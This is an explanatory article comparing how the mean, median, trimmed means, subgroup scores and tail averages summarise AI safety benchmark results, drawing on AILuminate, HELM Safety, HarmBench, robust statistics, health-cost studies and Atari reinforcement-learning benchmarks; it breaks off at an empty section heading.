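# Mean, median or results by subgroup: how to summarise an AI model's safety scores

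## What does a single safety score summarise?

An AI safety test measures how often, or how badly, an AI model produces harmful output. Testers send the model a fixed set of prompts, many of which ask for help with something dangerous or illegal. A judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether each response is unsafe, or how unsafe it is. The testers then summarise these verdicts in a few numbers, and usually in a single headline score for the whole test.

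A single safety score summarises thousands of verdicts, usually by taking their mean, or ordinary average. Testers can instead use the median, leave out the highest and lowest scores before averaging, average only the worst results, or report subgroups of prompts separately. On the same set of responses, these methods can give results that differ by a factor of eighty. The gap is widest when a model handles almost every prompt well and a few very badly. This pattern is common because developers train most current models to avoid harmful output, and unsafe responses have become uncommon on many tests.

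### From prompt to headline score

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes every step of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from the non-profit association MLCommons. The official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, which range from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, while others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and adds a cover story, such as being an AI-safety researcher. The model under test gets one prompt at a time and answers each one once.

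Several AI models act together as the judge. MLCommons trained some of them on responses that human annotators had labelled, three annotators to a response, with the majority deciding. The judge applies a written standard: a response about violent crime may describe it, for instance, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Each response gets one of two labels, violating or non-violating. The score is then a violation rate:

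violation rate = unsafe responses ÷ all responses × 100%

A model with 60 unsafe responses out of 12,000 has a rate of 0.5%. MLCommons divides that rate by the rate of a reference system, the weaker of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights, and grades the ratio. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio near 1 "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less. If the reference system's rate were 1%, this model would get "Very Good". MLCommons repeats the calculation for each hazard category, so a model gets 12 category grades as well as its overall grade.

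The overall grade is the part that other reports repeat. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that several leading models received "Very Good" or "Good" on this benchmark under standard use, and that safety performance dropped for every model under jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards). Each grade reduces 12,000 responses to one or two words. A headline result can also be a phrase without a number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate evaluations for harmful requests, benign requests, longer conversations, child safety and self-harm. Its executive summary condenses the results for harmful requests in single exchanges to the finding that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

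Published safety scores do not all run in the same direction. A fall from 5% to 2% in a violation rate is an improvement, but a fall from 0.98 to 0.95 in *HELM Safety* is a decline, because higher scores on its scale are safer. To produce those scores, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks. They averaged the scores of two AI judges on four of the benchmarks and measured accuracy on the fifth, a multiple-choice test. They then averaged the five benchmark scores and scaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Each benchmark has equal weight, so one with 100 prompts counts for as much as one with more than 58,000 questions.

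### Yes/no verdicts and graded harm scores

In the typical design, according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), a judge classes each response as harmful or not, and the headline score is the share of harmful responses. The alternative is to give each response a harm score, a number for how harmful it is. *Jagged Judges* (2026) contains instructions for both methods under the same safety policy. An AI judge either answers "safe" or "unsafe" or gives a rating from 1 to 5, where 3 means a partial violation and 4 means clearly harmful content.

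Graded scales differ in what they grade. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, rates the intent behind each prompt from 0 to 10, with 7 and above for lethal or catastrophic consequences. The score measures how severe the consequences could be if a model complies, so it would be the same whether the model refused or gave full instructions.

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people grade the responses themselves, as a harm score requires. The annotators rated 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models: 1,109 were safe (0), 95 low (1), 39 medium (2) and 7 high (3). A yes/no count treats the last three groups alike and gives 141 harmful responses, a violation rate of 11.28%. The grades add up to 194 points, an average of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3. The seven high responses make up 5% of the harmful responses and 11%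 of the points, but the second figure assumes that "high" is exactly three times as bad as "low".

A violation rate is the mean of scores that are 1 for each unsafe response and 0 for each safe one. The median of these scores is 0 whenever fewer than half the responses are unsafe, so it would be 0 for Hu and colleagues' data whether the annotators had found one harmful response or 600. The choice between mean and median is therefore only worth considering for graded scores. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded scale among possible improvements to their benchmark.

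Testers can break down either kind of score by stratum, a subgroup of test prompts that share a feature, such as hazard category, language or type of user. Zhang did this for six models tested on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. The mean rate of harmful responses was 17.5% for copyright requests, 15.0% for cybercrime and zero for harassment.

### Seven summaries of the same 1,000 scores

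Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the judge gives each response a harm score from 0 to 100. The model scores 1 on each of the 950 ordinary prompts and 80 on each of the 50 extreme ones.

Write n for the number of scores and put them in order of harm, so that s(1) is the lowest and s(n) the highest.

| Summary | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | [s(1) + … + s(n)] ÷ n | 4.95 |
| Median (n even) | [s(n/2) + s(n/2 + 1)] ÷ 2 | 1 |
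| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | [s(k+1) + … + s(n−k)] ÷ (n − 2k), with k = 10% of n | 1 |
| Interquartile mean | the same, with k = 25% of n | 1 |
| Stratum mean | sum of the scores in a stratum ÷ number of prompts in it | 1 (ordinary), 80 (extreme) |
| Worst-group score | highest of the stratum means | 80 |
| Tail average, worst 5% | [s(n−m+1) + … + s(n)] ÷ m, with m = 5% of n | 80 |

The mean is the total harm score, 950 × 1 + 50 × 80 = 4,950, divided by the 1,000 prompts, which gives 4.95. Weighting each group's mean by its share of the prompts gives the same result, since 95% have a mean of 1 and 5% have a mean of 80, and 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 4.95. The mean therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains, which its designers choose. MLCommons chose equal numbers for each hazard. Hu and colleagues chose prompts to cover their categories and severity levels, and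 warn that the mix is not an estimate of how common harm is in real use.

The median is the score in the middle of the ordered list. With 1,000 scores, it is halfway between the 500th and the 501st, which are both 1, so the median is 1.

A trimmed mean is the average of the scores left after the tester drops a fixed share from each end. Trimming 10% removes the 100 lowest scores and the 100 highest, which include all 50 extreme ones. A 5% trim would also have removed them. The interquartile mean drops a quarter of the scores from each end. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend it for comparing systems that learn tasks such as video games, because a few outlying tasks can dominate a mean. Statisticians measure a summary's resistance to outliers by its breakdown point, the share of scores that someone would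 have to make extreme before the summary could move arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is practically zero for the mean and half for the median.

A stratum mean is the average score within one subgroup of prompts, and the worst-group score is the stratum mean for the subgroup where the model does worst. That is the highest stratum mean on a harm scale and the lowest on a scale like HELM Safety's, where higher scores are better. To calculate either score, the tester needs labels that sort the prompts into subgroups.

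The tail average needs no labels. The tester sorts the scores and averages a fixed share of them, starting from the worst. In finance this is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. The result depends a good deal on the share chosen. In the example, the worst 5% of scores average 80, while the worst 10% average 40.5 because they also include 50 ordinary scores.

The worst-group score and the tail average agree in the example only because the extreme prompts form their own group. Suppose the tester instead sorts the prompts into ten hazard categories of 100, each containing five of the extreme prompts. Every category then has a mean of 4.95, so the worst-group score is also 4.95, while the tail average is still 80.

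The usual formula for the tail average can fail when scores are tied. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which uses the worst 5% of 901 prompts as its main measure of a model's risk, defines the tail average as the expected score given that the score is at or above the 95th percentile. When all the scores differ, this amounts to averaging the worst 5%. In the example, exactly 95% of the scores are 1, so by a common definition the 95th percentile is also 1. Every score is at or above that, so the formula gives the plain mean, 4.95. Averaging the 50 worst scores directly avoids the problem, which could easily come up in practice because judges who use a short scale produce many tied scores.

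### Two senses of "distort"

The mean in the example is 4.95, a score that no prompt received. People who object that the mean distorts the result may mean that it is about five times the ordinary score of 1, or that it is only about a sixteenth of the extreme score of 80. Switching to the median or a trimmed mean fixes the first problem but makes the second worse, because both equal 1, which is even further from 80. The tail average describes the extreme case better, at the expense of the ordinary one.

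The mean preserves the total harm. Multiplying 4.95 by 1,000 prompts gives the full 4,950 points. The extreme prompts supply 4,000 of those points, so 5% of the test accounts for 81% of the harm. Multiplying the median by 1,000 gives 1,000 points, about a fifth of the true total.

The choice of summary can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model scores 4.95 on every prompt, which is mildly bad. The two models have the same mean, but the second model's median is nearly five times worse, while the first model's tail average is sixteen times worse.

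The summaries also differ in which improvements they reflect. If the first model's developers halved the harm on the 50 extreme prompts, from 80 to 40, the mean would fall to 2.95 and the tail average to 40, but the median and both trimmed means would stay at 1. A team working to improve its median would therefore have no reason to work on the extreme prompts. If the developers instead reduced the harm on the ordinary prompts from 1 to 0, the median would drop to 0 while the tail average stayed at 80.

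The right summary of a model's safety scores depends on which quantity the reader wants to learn. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, as distinct from the method used to estimate it. Ghosh and colleagues intended their single grade for people without technical training who must decide whether to release, buy or permit a system, and their hazard grades for people who want to know where it is weak. Someone adding up the harm from a widely used service wants something close to a mean, if the test's prompts resemble what users send. The median describes how the model treats a typical prompt, but it doesn't help an official decide whether the model's worst failures are tolerable.

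## Does the statistical case against the mean apply to catastrophic failures?

Statisticians have long warned that a few extreme values can distort a mean. This is the main argument for reporting a median or a trimmed mean instead, but it depends on where the extreme values come from. The statisticians who developed it worked mostly with measurements, in which an extreme value was likely to be a mistake or a stray reading. In a safety test, a very high harm score may correctly record a very harmful response, which is what the testers were looking for.

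### Tukey's contaminated samples

The statistician John Tukey gave the argument its modern form in a 1960 paper, which *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) quotes at length. Tukey took values from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and replaced a small share ε of them with values from a normal distribution with the same mean but three times the spread (variance 9). The mixture looks almost normal but occasionally produces a value far from the centre.

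The standard deviation is the best measure of spread for purely normal data, but the average distance from the mean, a cruder measure, is better once about 2 values in 1,000 are contamination from the wider population. The mean holds up better than the standard deviation, but *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) puts its efficiency at about 70% when contamination reaches 10%. Efficiency is the variance of the best available estimate divided by the variance of the one in use, so at 70% a researcher needs about 43% more data to get the same precision. A mean with 6% of the values trimmed from each end stays above 95% efficiency at every level of contamination from 0 to 10%. Tukey recommended the trimmed mean as a "frequently useful compromise".

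According to Hampel, bad values usually come from measurement blunders, misplaced decimal points, copying errors, and accidentally measuring a member of a different population. Hampel considers it normal for 5% to 10% of the values in a data set to be wrong. The survey also describes a model by Peter Huber, another founder of the field, in which each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and could be anything with probability ε. A researcher who believes this model wants to learn about the good observations, so it makes sense to choose a summary that the others can barely change.

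Hampel's example is a set of ten differences in extra sleep, in hours, between two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had used for decades as a sample of normally distributed data. Nine of the differences lie between 0.0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the 10%-trimmed mean 1.40 and the median 1.30. Without the 4.6, the mean drops to 1.24. Hampel settles on about 1.3 as the best single figure, which is sensible if the 4.6 was a misreading or if the aim is to describe what the drugs usually do. But if the tenth patient really slept 4.6 hours longer, the ten patients together gained 15.8 hours, and only the mean, multiplied by ten, gives that total.

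### How far extreme scores can move a summary

Statisticians use two main measures of how well a summary resists extreme values. The influence function, which Hampel calls the influence curve, describes the effect of a tiny amount of extra data at a chosen value x:

influence(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] ÷ ε

Here T is the summary, F is the distribution of the scores, and δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats this as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. If μ is the mean of F, mixing in a share ε at x changes the mean to (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε leaves x − μ, so a score's influence on the mean grows in proportion to its distance from the mean, without limit. For a trimmed mean, the influence stops growing once x passes the trimming point. For the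 median, it depends only on whether x is above or below the median.

Tukey's sensitivity curve does the same for an actual set of scores. As Huber (2002) explains in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, the analyst adds one score and multiplies the change in the summary by the new number of scores. The 1,000 scores from the previous section, 950 of them 1 and 50 of them 80, have a mean of 4.95. If an extra response scores 80, the mean's sensitivity is 80 − 4.95 = 75.05, and the mean rises by 75.05 / 1,001, or about 0.075. The median and the 10%-trimmed mean stay at 1, as they would if the extra response had scored 100.

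The second measure is the breakdown point. It is 0 for the mean, because a single score can move the mean arbitrarily far, and one half for the median. For a trimmed mean that drops a share *a* of the scores at each end, it is *a*.

The mean's breakdown point of 0 matters less on a harm scale that stops at 100, because the cap limits how far each false score can move the mean. One false score among 1,000 can shift it by at most 0.1. A larger share of errors can still distort it, and turning 50 of the ordinary scores into false 100s would double the mean from 4.95 to 9.9.

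The median resists errors, but on normal data its efficiency is only about 64%, so it needs a sample of roughly 157 to match the precision of the mean of 100 observations. Huber considers it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to uncritically use a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

The breakdown point also shows how many real failures a summary can leave out. In the table, the test always has 1,000 prompts, but the number on which the model scores 80 instead of 1 increases.

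| Extreme prompts | Mean | 10%-trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 10.9 | 1 |
| 499 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 1 |
| 501 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 80 |

With 200 extreme prompts, trimming removes 100 of them along with 100 ordinary ones. That leaves 700 scores of 1 and 100 scores of 80, which average 10.9. The median stays at 1 until the extreme prompts make up half the test. Going from 499 to 501 extreme prompts raises the median from 1 to 80, but raises the mean by less than 0.2. The median's insensitivity below the halfway point would be valuable if the high scores were errors, but if they are real, a model with 499 catastrophic failures gets the same median as a model with none.

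### When the extreme values are real

Hampel says robust methods do not apply when the members of a population really do differ widely and the researcher wants the average over the whole population. For example, a few people earn enormous sums, and a researcher who wants average income cannot treat them as mistakes. Hampel's only advice is to take great care over the tail of the distribution and otherwise "hope and pray", though Hampel also thinks such cases are much rarer than people suppose. A safety test seems to be such a case, at least where the judge has scored the worst responses correctly, because the testers include dangerous requests on purpose and expect the responses to differ.

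Tukey's set-up also differs from a safety test because both of its populations were symmetrical and had the same mean. The mean, median and trimmed mean of the mixture were therefore the same number, and Tukey compared how precisely each could be used to estimate it from a sample. In the safety example, the two strata are centred on 1 and 80, so the true mean is 4.95 and the true median is 1, however many prompts the testers use. Efficiency is a measure for comparing ways of estimating the same quantity, so Tukey's comparisons can't show that the median is a better choice here.

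Suppose testers repeat a test many times, each time drawing 1,000 prompts at random from a very large pool in which 5% are extreme. The mean would have a standard error of about 0.54, so most results would fall between 3.9 and 6.0. The median would be 1 practically every time, which is 3.95 too low as an estimate of average harm, and a larger test would not reduce that error.

Replacing a mean with a median therefore changes the estimand, the quantity being estimated, so testers have to choose that quantity before they choose a statistic. They may have good reasons to estimate a different quantity, but the median's resistance to outliers is not one of them. Hampel makes a similar point against defenders of the mean, whose main fallacy is to assume that "we always want to estimate the expected value of the observations". Researchers often want a value from the bulk of the data instead.

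### Total harm depends on the mean

The strongest reason to want the mean is arithmetical:

total harm = number of uses × mean harm per use

This holds for any set of scores, however skewed, because the mean is the total divided by the count.

Health economists have also debated whether to use the mean for skewed data. Treatment costs are usually skewed because a few patients have complications, need a second operation or stay in hospital for a long time. Researchers often responded by reporting medians or by using tests designed for skewed data. Thompson and Barber (2000) objected in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?* that a health service needs to know its total budget, which is the mean cost multiplied by the number of patients.

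One of their examples is a trial of two operations for heavy menstrual bleeding, hysterectomy and the less invasive endometrial resection. Resection had a median cost of £523 and a mean of £790. A hospital that used the median to budget for 1,000 resections would set aside £523,000 and face a bill of £790,000. Hysterectomy costs were less skewed, with a median of £1,053 and a mean of £1,110. Comparing the medians therefore gives a saving of £530 per patient from resection, but the average saving in the trial was £320.

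Statistical tests can mislead in the same way. In a trial for low back pain, an exercise programme cost £360 per patient on average and usual care cost £508. A t test, which compares means, found no good evidence of a difference (p = 0.32). A Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the costs and which researchers often read as a comparison of medians, gave p = 0.02. Thompson and Barber write that the second result would have been extremely misleading as evidence about cost. Both calculations are correct, but costs that tend to rank lower can still add up to as much or more in total.

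Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010) raise a similar objection to trimming in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, which covers 97 papers. Methods that trim or truncate data assume that some of the high values are contamination. In cost data the high values are real, so the reviewers warn that trimming can badly bias the estimate of the mean. The same reasoning applies to a harm score of 80 that a judge has assigned correctly.

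*The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a literature review, calls the median the statistically more appropriate description of skewed costs, but it reports mean costs where possible because decision makers use them to budget. It recommends that studies report both figures.

Harm scores add up like money only if one response scoring 80 is as bad as eighty responses scoring 1. Doubting this is not usually a reason to prefer the median. Someone who believes a catastrophe is worse than any number of minor harms should want to give extreme scores more weight than the mean does, and the median gives their size no weight.

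Means also have a practical advantage, which is that they combine. A tester who knows the stratum means can recalculate the overall mean for a different mix of prompts without running the test again. Medians do not allow this. Suppose a test has two strata with three prompts each:

| | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Stratum medians | Overall median | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 80, 80 | 1 and 80 | 1 | 27.3 |
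| Second model | 1, 1, 80 | 80, 80, 80 | 1 and 80 | 80 | 53.7 |

The two models have identical stratum medians, but their overall medians are 1 and 80, so a reader could not work out either overall median from the stratum medians alone.

### Two models that the median ranks the wrong way round

Suppose a company must choose between two models. Model A scores 1 on 60% of prompts and 80 on the other 40%. Model B scores 2 on every prompt. A's median is 1 and B's is 2, so a company that compared medians would choose A. But A's mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 80 = 32.6, more than sixteen times B's mean of 2.

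Comparing the medians here amounts to a majority vote among the prompts, in which the size of each win or loss doesn't count. On a test of 1,000 prompts, A beats B by 1 point on 600 and loses by 78 points on 400. A therefore has the better median, but choosing it avoids 600 points of harm and adds 31,200. A's median would still be 1 if its 400 bad responses had all scored 100.

Trimmed means rank A and B correctly here. A's 10%-trimmed mean is 30.6 and its interquartile mean is 24.7, both far above B's 2. But trimmed means can give the wrong ranking when failures are rarer. If A scored 80 on only 10% of prompts, its mean would be 8.9, still more than four times B's, but its 10%-trimmed mean would be 1, which would rank A as safer. Many safety tests now find unsafe responses at rates below 10%, so using a trimmed mean could easily lead to this mistake.

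### Estimating the mean more robustly

Testers can keep the mean as the quantity they want to estimate and still doubt that the ordinary sample average estimates it well. When failures are rare and severe, that average depends heavily on how many of them the sample happens to include. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys estimators developed for this problem. Unlike the median, these estimators are designed to estimate the true mean.

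The best known of these estimators is median-of-means. The analyst divides n scores into k blocks of equal size m, calculates the mean of each block, and takes the median of the k block means. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, each block mean has at least a 75% chance of falling within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The final estimate can be off by more than that only if at least half the block means are, and the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8). A few extreme scores can distort a few block means, but the median of the block means stays roughly the same.

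The advantage over the ordinary average appears when the analyst demands very high confidence. Let δ be the acceptable probability of a larger error. If the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, the general guarantees are:

- for the ordinary average, an error of at most σ√(1/(nδ))
- for median-of-means with about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, an error of at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

As δ shrinks, 1/δ grows much faster than its logarithm, so median-of-means eventually has a smaller guaranteed error than the ordinary average. Because of the factor of 32, this happens only when δ falls below about 0.6%. At the usual 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), its guaranteed error is about twice that of the ordinary average. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) notes the same drawback in both median-of-means and trimmed means. Their error bounds have the best possible form, but the constants are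 large and the guarantees are for worst-case distributions.

A more serious problem is that the median can hide rare failures. Suppose a model gives 5 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts, and the judge records 1 for each unsafe response and 0 for each safe one. The violation rate is 0.5%. If an analyst splits the results into 20 blocks of 50, at most 5 blocks contain a failure. At least 15 blocks have a mean of 0, so the median of the block means is 0. The same is true for any split into 11 or more equal blocks.

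This result is consistent with the theorem. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.07, so with blocks of 50 the theorem allows an error of about 0.02, or 2 percentage points. An estimate of 0% for a rate of 0.5% is well within that. The guarantee is too loose to be useful for a rate this low. Lugosi and Mendelson also give a sharper result for data that are not too skewed, but the skewness of these scores is about four times its limit.

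The method does better when failures are common enough to appear in most blocks. In the example with 50 extreme prompts, each block of 50 prompts contains an average of 2.5 extreme ones, and the estimate will usually be 4.16, 4.95 or 5.74, reasonably close to the true mean of 4.95.

Trimming can also estimate the mean if the trimmed share shrinks as the sample grows. In the version Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, half the data is used to set an upper and a lower limit. Any score in the other half that falls outside the limits is moved to the nearest one, and that half is then averaged. For 95% confidence, the limits cut off about 2.7% of the scores at each end with 1,000 scores in each half, and about 0.03% with 100,000. On skewed data, a fixed 10% trim settles on a number other than the mean as the test grows. Even the shrinking trim would fail on the model with 5 unsafe responses in 1,000,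 because cutting off 2.7% at the top would usually set the upper limit at 0 and turn every failure into a 0.

Both methods make a model look safer than it is, because rare failures all lie at one end of the scale. A harm score or violation rate comes out too low, and a score on a scale where higher is safer would come out too high.

For most safety tests it is simpler to report the ordinary mean with its uncertainty. Mihaylova and colleagues prefer simple methods for large samples. Thompson and Barber check such results with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the mean each time. In the trial of the two operations, with groups of 78 and 70 patients, the standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean cost was £204 to £437, and the bootstrap interval was £192 to £426. A wide interval shows readers that the mean is uncertain without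 changing what the mean measures.

### What a typical user meets

The median is the right summary for some questions, such as what a model usually does. Thompson and Barber accept it as a description of a "typical" cost for one person, and the equivalent for a safety test is the harm in a typical response. In the example with 50 extreme prompts, the median of 1 describes the model's usual behaviour better than the mean of 4.95.

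A median can also help a team monitor ordinary behaviour. Suppose an update makes the model slightly worse on everyday requests, and all 950 ordinary scores rise from 1 to 2. The median doubles, while the mean rises from 4.95 to 5.9. A dozen more extreme responses could raise the mean by about as much, so the team couldn't tell from the mean alone which had happened.

A typical user's experience can differ from the typical response because most people send many prompts. If extreme prompts made up 5% of real use and were spread evenly among users, a person would have a better than even chance of getting at least one extreme response within 14 prompts, since 0.95 to the power of 14 is about 0.49. The typical user would soon see a failure that the median doesn't reflect. But if a small group of users sent nearly all the extreme prompts, most people would never see such a failure, and the median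 would describe their experience well.

According to Huber, Tukey thought it perfectly proper to routinely calculate both classical and robust summaries, and to "think hard" whenever they differed enough to matter. Hampel likewise preferred to set outliers aside for separate treatment rather than discard them. A safety team that sees a mean of 4.95 and a median of 1 has good reason to read the 50 responses that cause the gap.

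## What happens when a benchmark replaces its mean with a median or trimmed mean?

Researchers who train AI systems to play video games switched from means to medians, and many later switched to interquartile means. Other researchers have studied what each summary leaves out. Their findings apply only partly to safety tests, because the extreme scores they worried about were mostly unusual successes.

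### Two changes of summary in Atari benchmarks

Game-playing agents usually learn by reinforcement learning: the program tries actions, receives a reward for some of them and adjusts itself to earn more. One standard test, Atari 100k, gives an agent the equivalent of two to three hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. Because every game counts points differently, researchers rescale the results:

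human-normalised score = (agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

An agent that does no better than random play gets 0, and one that matches an average human gets 1. There is no general upper limit. In a longer test with 55 games, Agarwal and colleagues found two algorithms that scored above 50 on a single game, *James Bond*. A score of 50 on one game adds 50 ÷ 55, or about 0.91, to the mean. An agent could therefore have a mean close to the human score of 1 while doing no better than random play in the other 54 games.

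To avoid this, researchers using Atari 100k commonly reported the median of the 26 game scores. Agarwal and colleagues tested how reliable that median was by training five algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drawing small sets of runs to see what a team with less computing power would have reported. Most published results came from three or five runs per game, but the medians varied so much between sets that they took 50 to 100 runs to settle, and few research groups had the computing power for that many. When Agarwal's team artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement reliably from medians, and they needed 100 runs to detect a 10% rise.

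Medians from a few runs were also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average improvement of 0.08 over a competing algorithm.

The median also ignores the size of most scores, and more runs do not fix this. The twelve lowest of an agent's 26 game scores could all fall to zero without changing its median.

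Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean instead, calculated from a single list of every run of every game. Ten runs of each of 26 games give 260 scores, and the interquartile mean is the average of the middle 130. A few games with very high scores can't dominate the result, but zeros on nearly half the games would still lower it sharply. Detecting a given improvement also takes far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

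*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports interquartile means on Atari 100k because agents easily master Breakout, Boxing and Krull, and their high scores on those games inflate the mean. The choice of average can also change which algorithm ranks first. *ANO* (2026) introduces a training algorithm that ranks first on Atari by median and interquartile mean but not by mean, which the paper attributes to a few games with very high scores. However, the algorithm's lead over its nearest rival in interquartile mean is too small to distinguish from zero.

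### What the interquartile mean discards

The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs, was meant to protect a comparison from a few extreme results. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that on Atari 100k it removes whole games. For agents with five runs per game, they found that almost all the runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fell in the top quarter, and almost all the runs of Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway fell in the bottom quarter. An agent's developers could give up on the games in the bottom quarter without lowering its interquartile mean.

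The objection is strongest when scores differ much more between games than between repeated runs of the same game, because trimming then removes the same games every time. If scores varied more between runs, trimming would mostly remove lucky and unlucky runs, which is closer to what a researcher wants.

Lim and colleagues also show how uneven the underlying results were. Earlier agents with a mean of about 1, the human level, had beaten the human score on only 8 to 11 of the 26 games. The researchers split the games into 13 on which four earlier agents had averaged at least 75% of the human level and 13 on which they had averaged less. DIAMOND, which had the best overall mean (1.46), scored 21 times higher on the first group than on the second, where it was the worst of the agents compared. It also led on almost all the summaries that Agarwal and colleagues had recommended, so switching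 to those summaries did not reveal its weakness on the second group.

Agarwal and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the 55-game test. Newer algorithms had higher medians and interquartile means, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level.

*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the median can sometimes reflect failures that the interquartile mean leaves out. The paper compares seven methods for making an agent explore, in 13 simulated environments with 20 runs in each. It measures coverage, the share of the environment the agent had visited, averaged over training. One variant of the paper's own method ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median.

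This variant had collapsed on some runs in the two hardest mazes. Its average coverage was 0.09 in the hardest maze and 0.77 in the other, compared with 0.32 and 0.94 for the best variant. The interquartile mean excluded the collapsed runs because it dropped the lowest quarter of all 260 runs. The median was taken across the 13 environment averages, which the collapsed runs had already lowered. If the variant had averaged 0.94 in the second maze, its median across environments would have been 0.87 instead of 0.83, enough for second place.

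Yang and colleagues take this as support for the interquartile mean, because it reflects typical performance without either extreme determining the result. For someone who needs a method that never collapses, the same result is a reason not to use it. The median's advantage here was partly luck, because the failures affected it only by moving one environment from above the middle of the list to below it. In the harder maze, where coverage was low for every method, the variant's average could have fallen from 0.09 to zero without changing the median.

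### When the outliers are failures

On Atari 100k, the human-normalised scores that Lim and colleagues examined run from −0.08 to 8.3. An agent can score many times the human level but can hardly do worse than random play, so the outliers that distort the mean are high scores. A researcher who wants a generally capable learning algorithm has good reason to limit how much a very high score on one game can count.

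Safety scores have their long tail at the unsafe end. A model that handles most prompts well has harm scores bunched near zero, with a few very high ones. On a scale where higher is safer, its scores bunch near the top, with a few very low ones. In either case, an interquartile mean drops both ends, which removes the failures at the unsafe end and mostly ordinary responses at the safe end.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended a second summary, the optimality gap, which does treat the two ends differently. It measures how far an agent falls short of a target on average:

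optimality gap = mean of max(0, target − score)

With a target of 1, the optimality gap counts a score of 50 on *James Bond* the same as a score of 1, and a score of 0.2 as a shortfall of 0.8. Successes beyond the target therefore can't make up for failures elsewhere. Lim and colleagues criticise the measure for ignoring progress above the human level, which is a fair complaint about games, but many safety scores can't go above 1. When no score exceeds 1, the optimality gap is 1 minus the mean, so the only remedy from the Atari debate that counts failures in full gives a safety tester the same information as the mean.

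A trimmed mean can still show failure when the failure is widespread. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered versions of Atari games, most of them simplified. In one version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. They summarised the results with interquartile means and still found a significant drop for every agent, because the agents failed on so many of the altered games. The same summary could have hidden a collapse confined to the worst quarter of the results.

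### Yes/no scores collapse to zero

Suppose a yes/no test scores unsafe responses 1 and safe responses 0, and a model responds unsafely to 30 of 1,000 prompts. The mean is 0.03, a violation rate of 3%. The median is 0, as it is for any violation rate below 50%. A mean trimmed by 5% at each end drops the 50 highest scores, including all 30 violations, and the 50 lowest. The remaining 900 scores are all 0, so the trimmed mean is also 0.

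A second model with 3 violations and a third with 50 would also have a median and trimmed mean of 0. If safe responses scored 1 and unsafe ones 0, all three models would have a perfect median and trimmed mean of 1.

A smaller trim lets some of the failures through. Dropping 1% at each end removes 10 violations and 10 zeros, leaving 20 violations among 980 responses, or 2.0%. In general, if the violation rate is p and the tester drops a share *a* of the scores at each end:

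trimmed mean = (p − a) ÷ (1 − 2a), for p between a and 1 − a

Below that range the result is 0, and above it the result is 100%. The table applies the formula to four violation rates.

| Violation rate (mean) | 5%-trimmed mean | Interquartile mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | 61.1% | 70% | 100% |

The trimmed means understate violation rates below 50% and overstate those above. Anyone who knows the violation rate can calculate them, so they add no information. But you can't always work out the rate from a trimmed mean, because a trimmed mean of 0 fits any rate from zero up to the share trimmed.

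Yes/no scores also have no outlier problem for trimming to solve, because every violation scores 1 and no single response can dominate the mean. Some violations may be much more serious than others, but yes/no scores don't record severity, so no choice of average can recover it.

### Six models on HELM Safety

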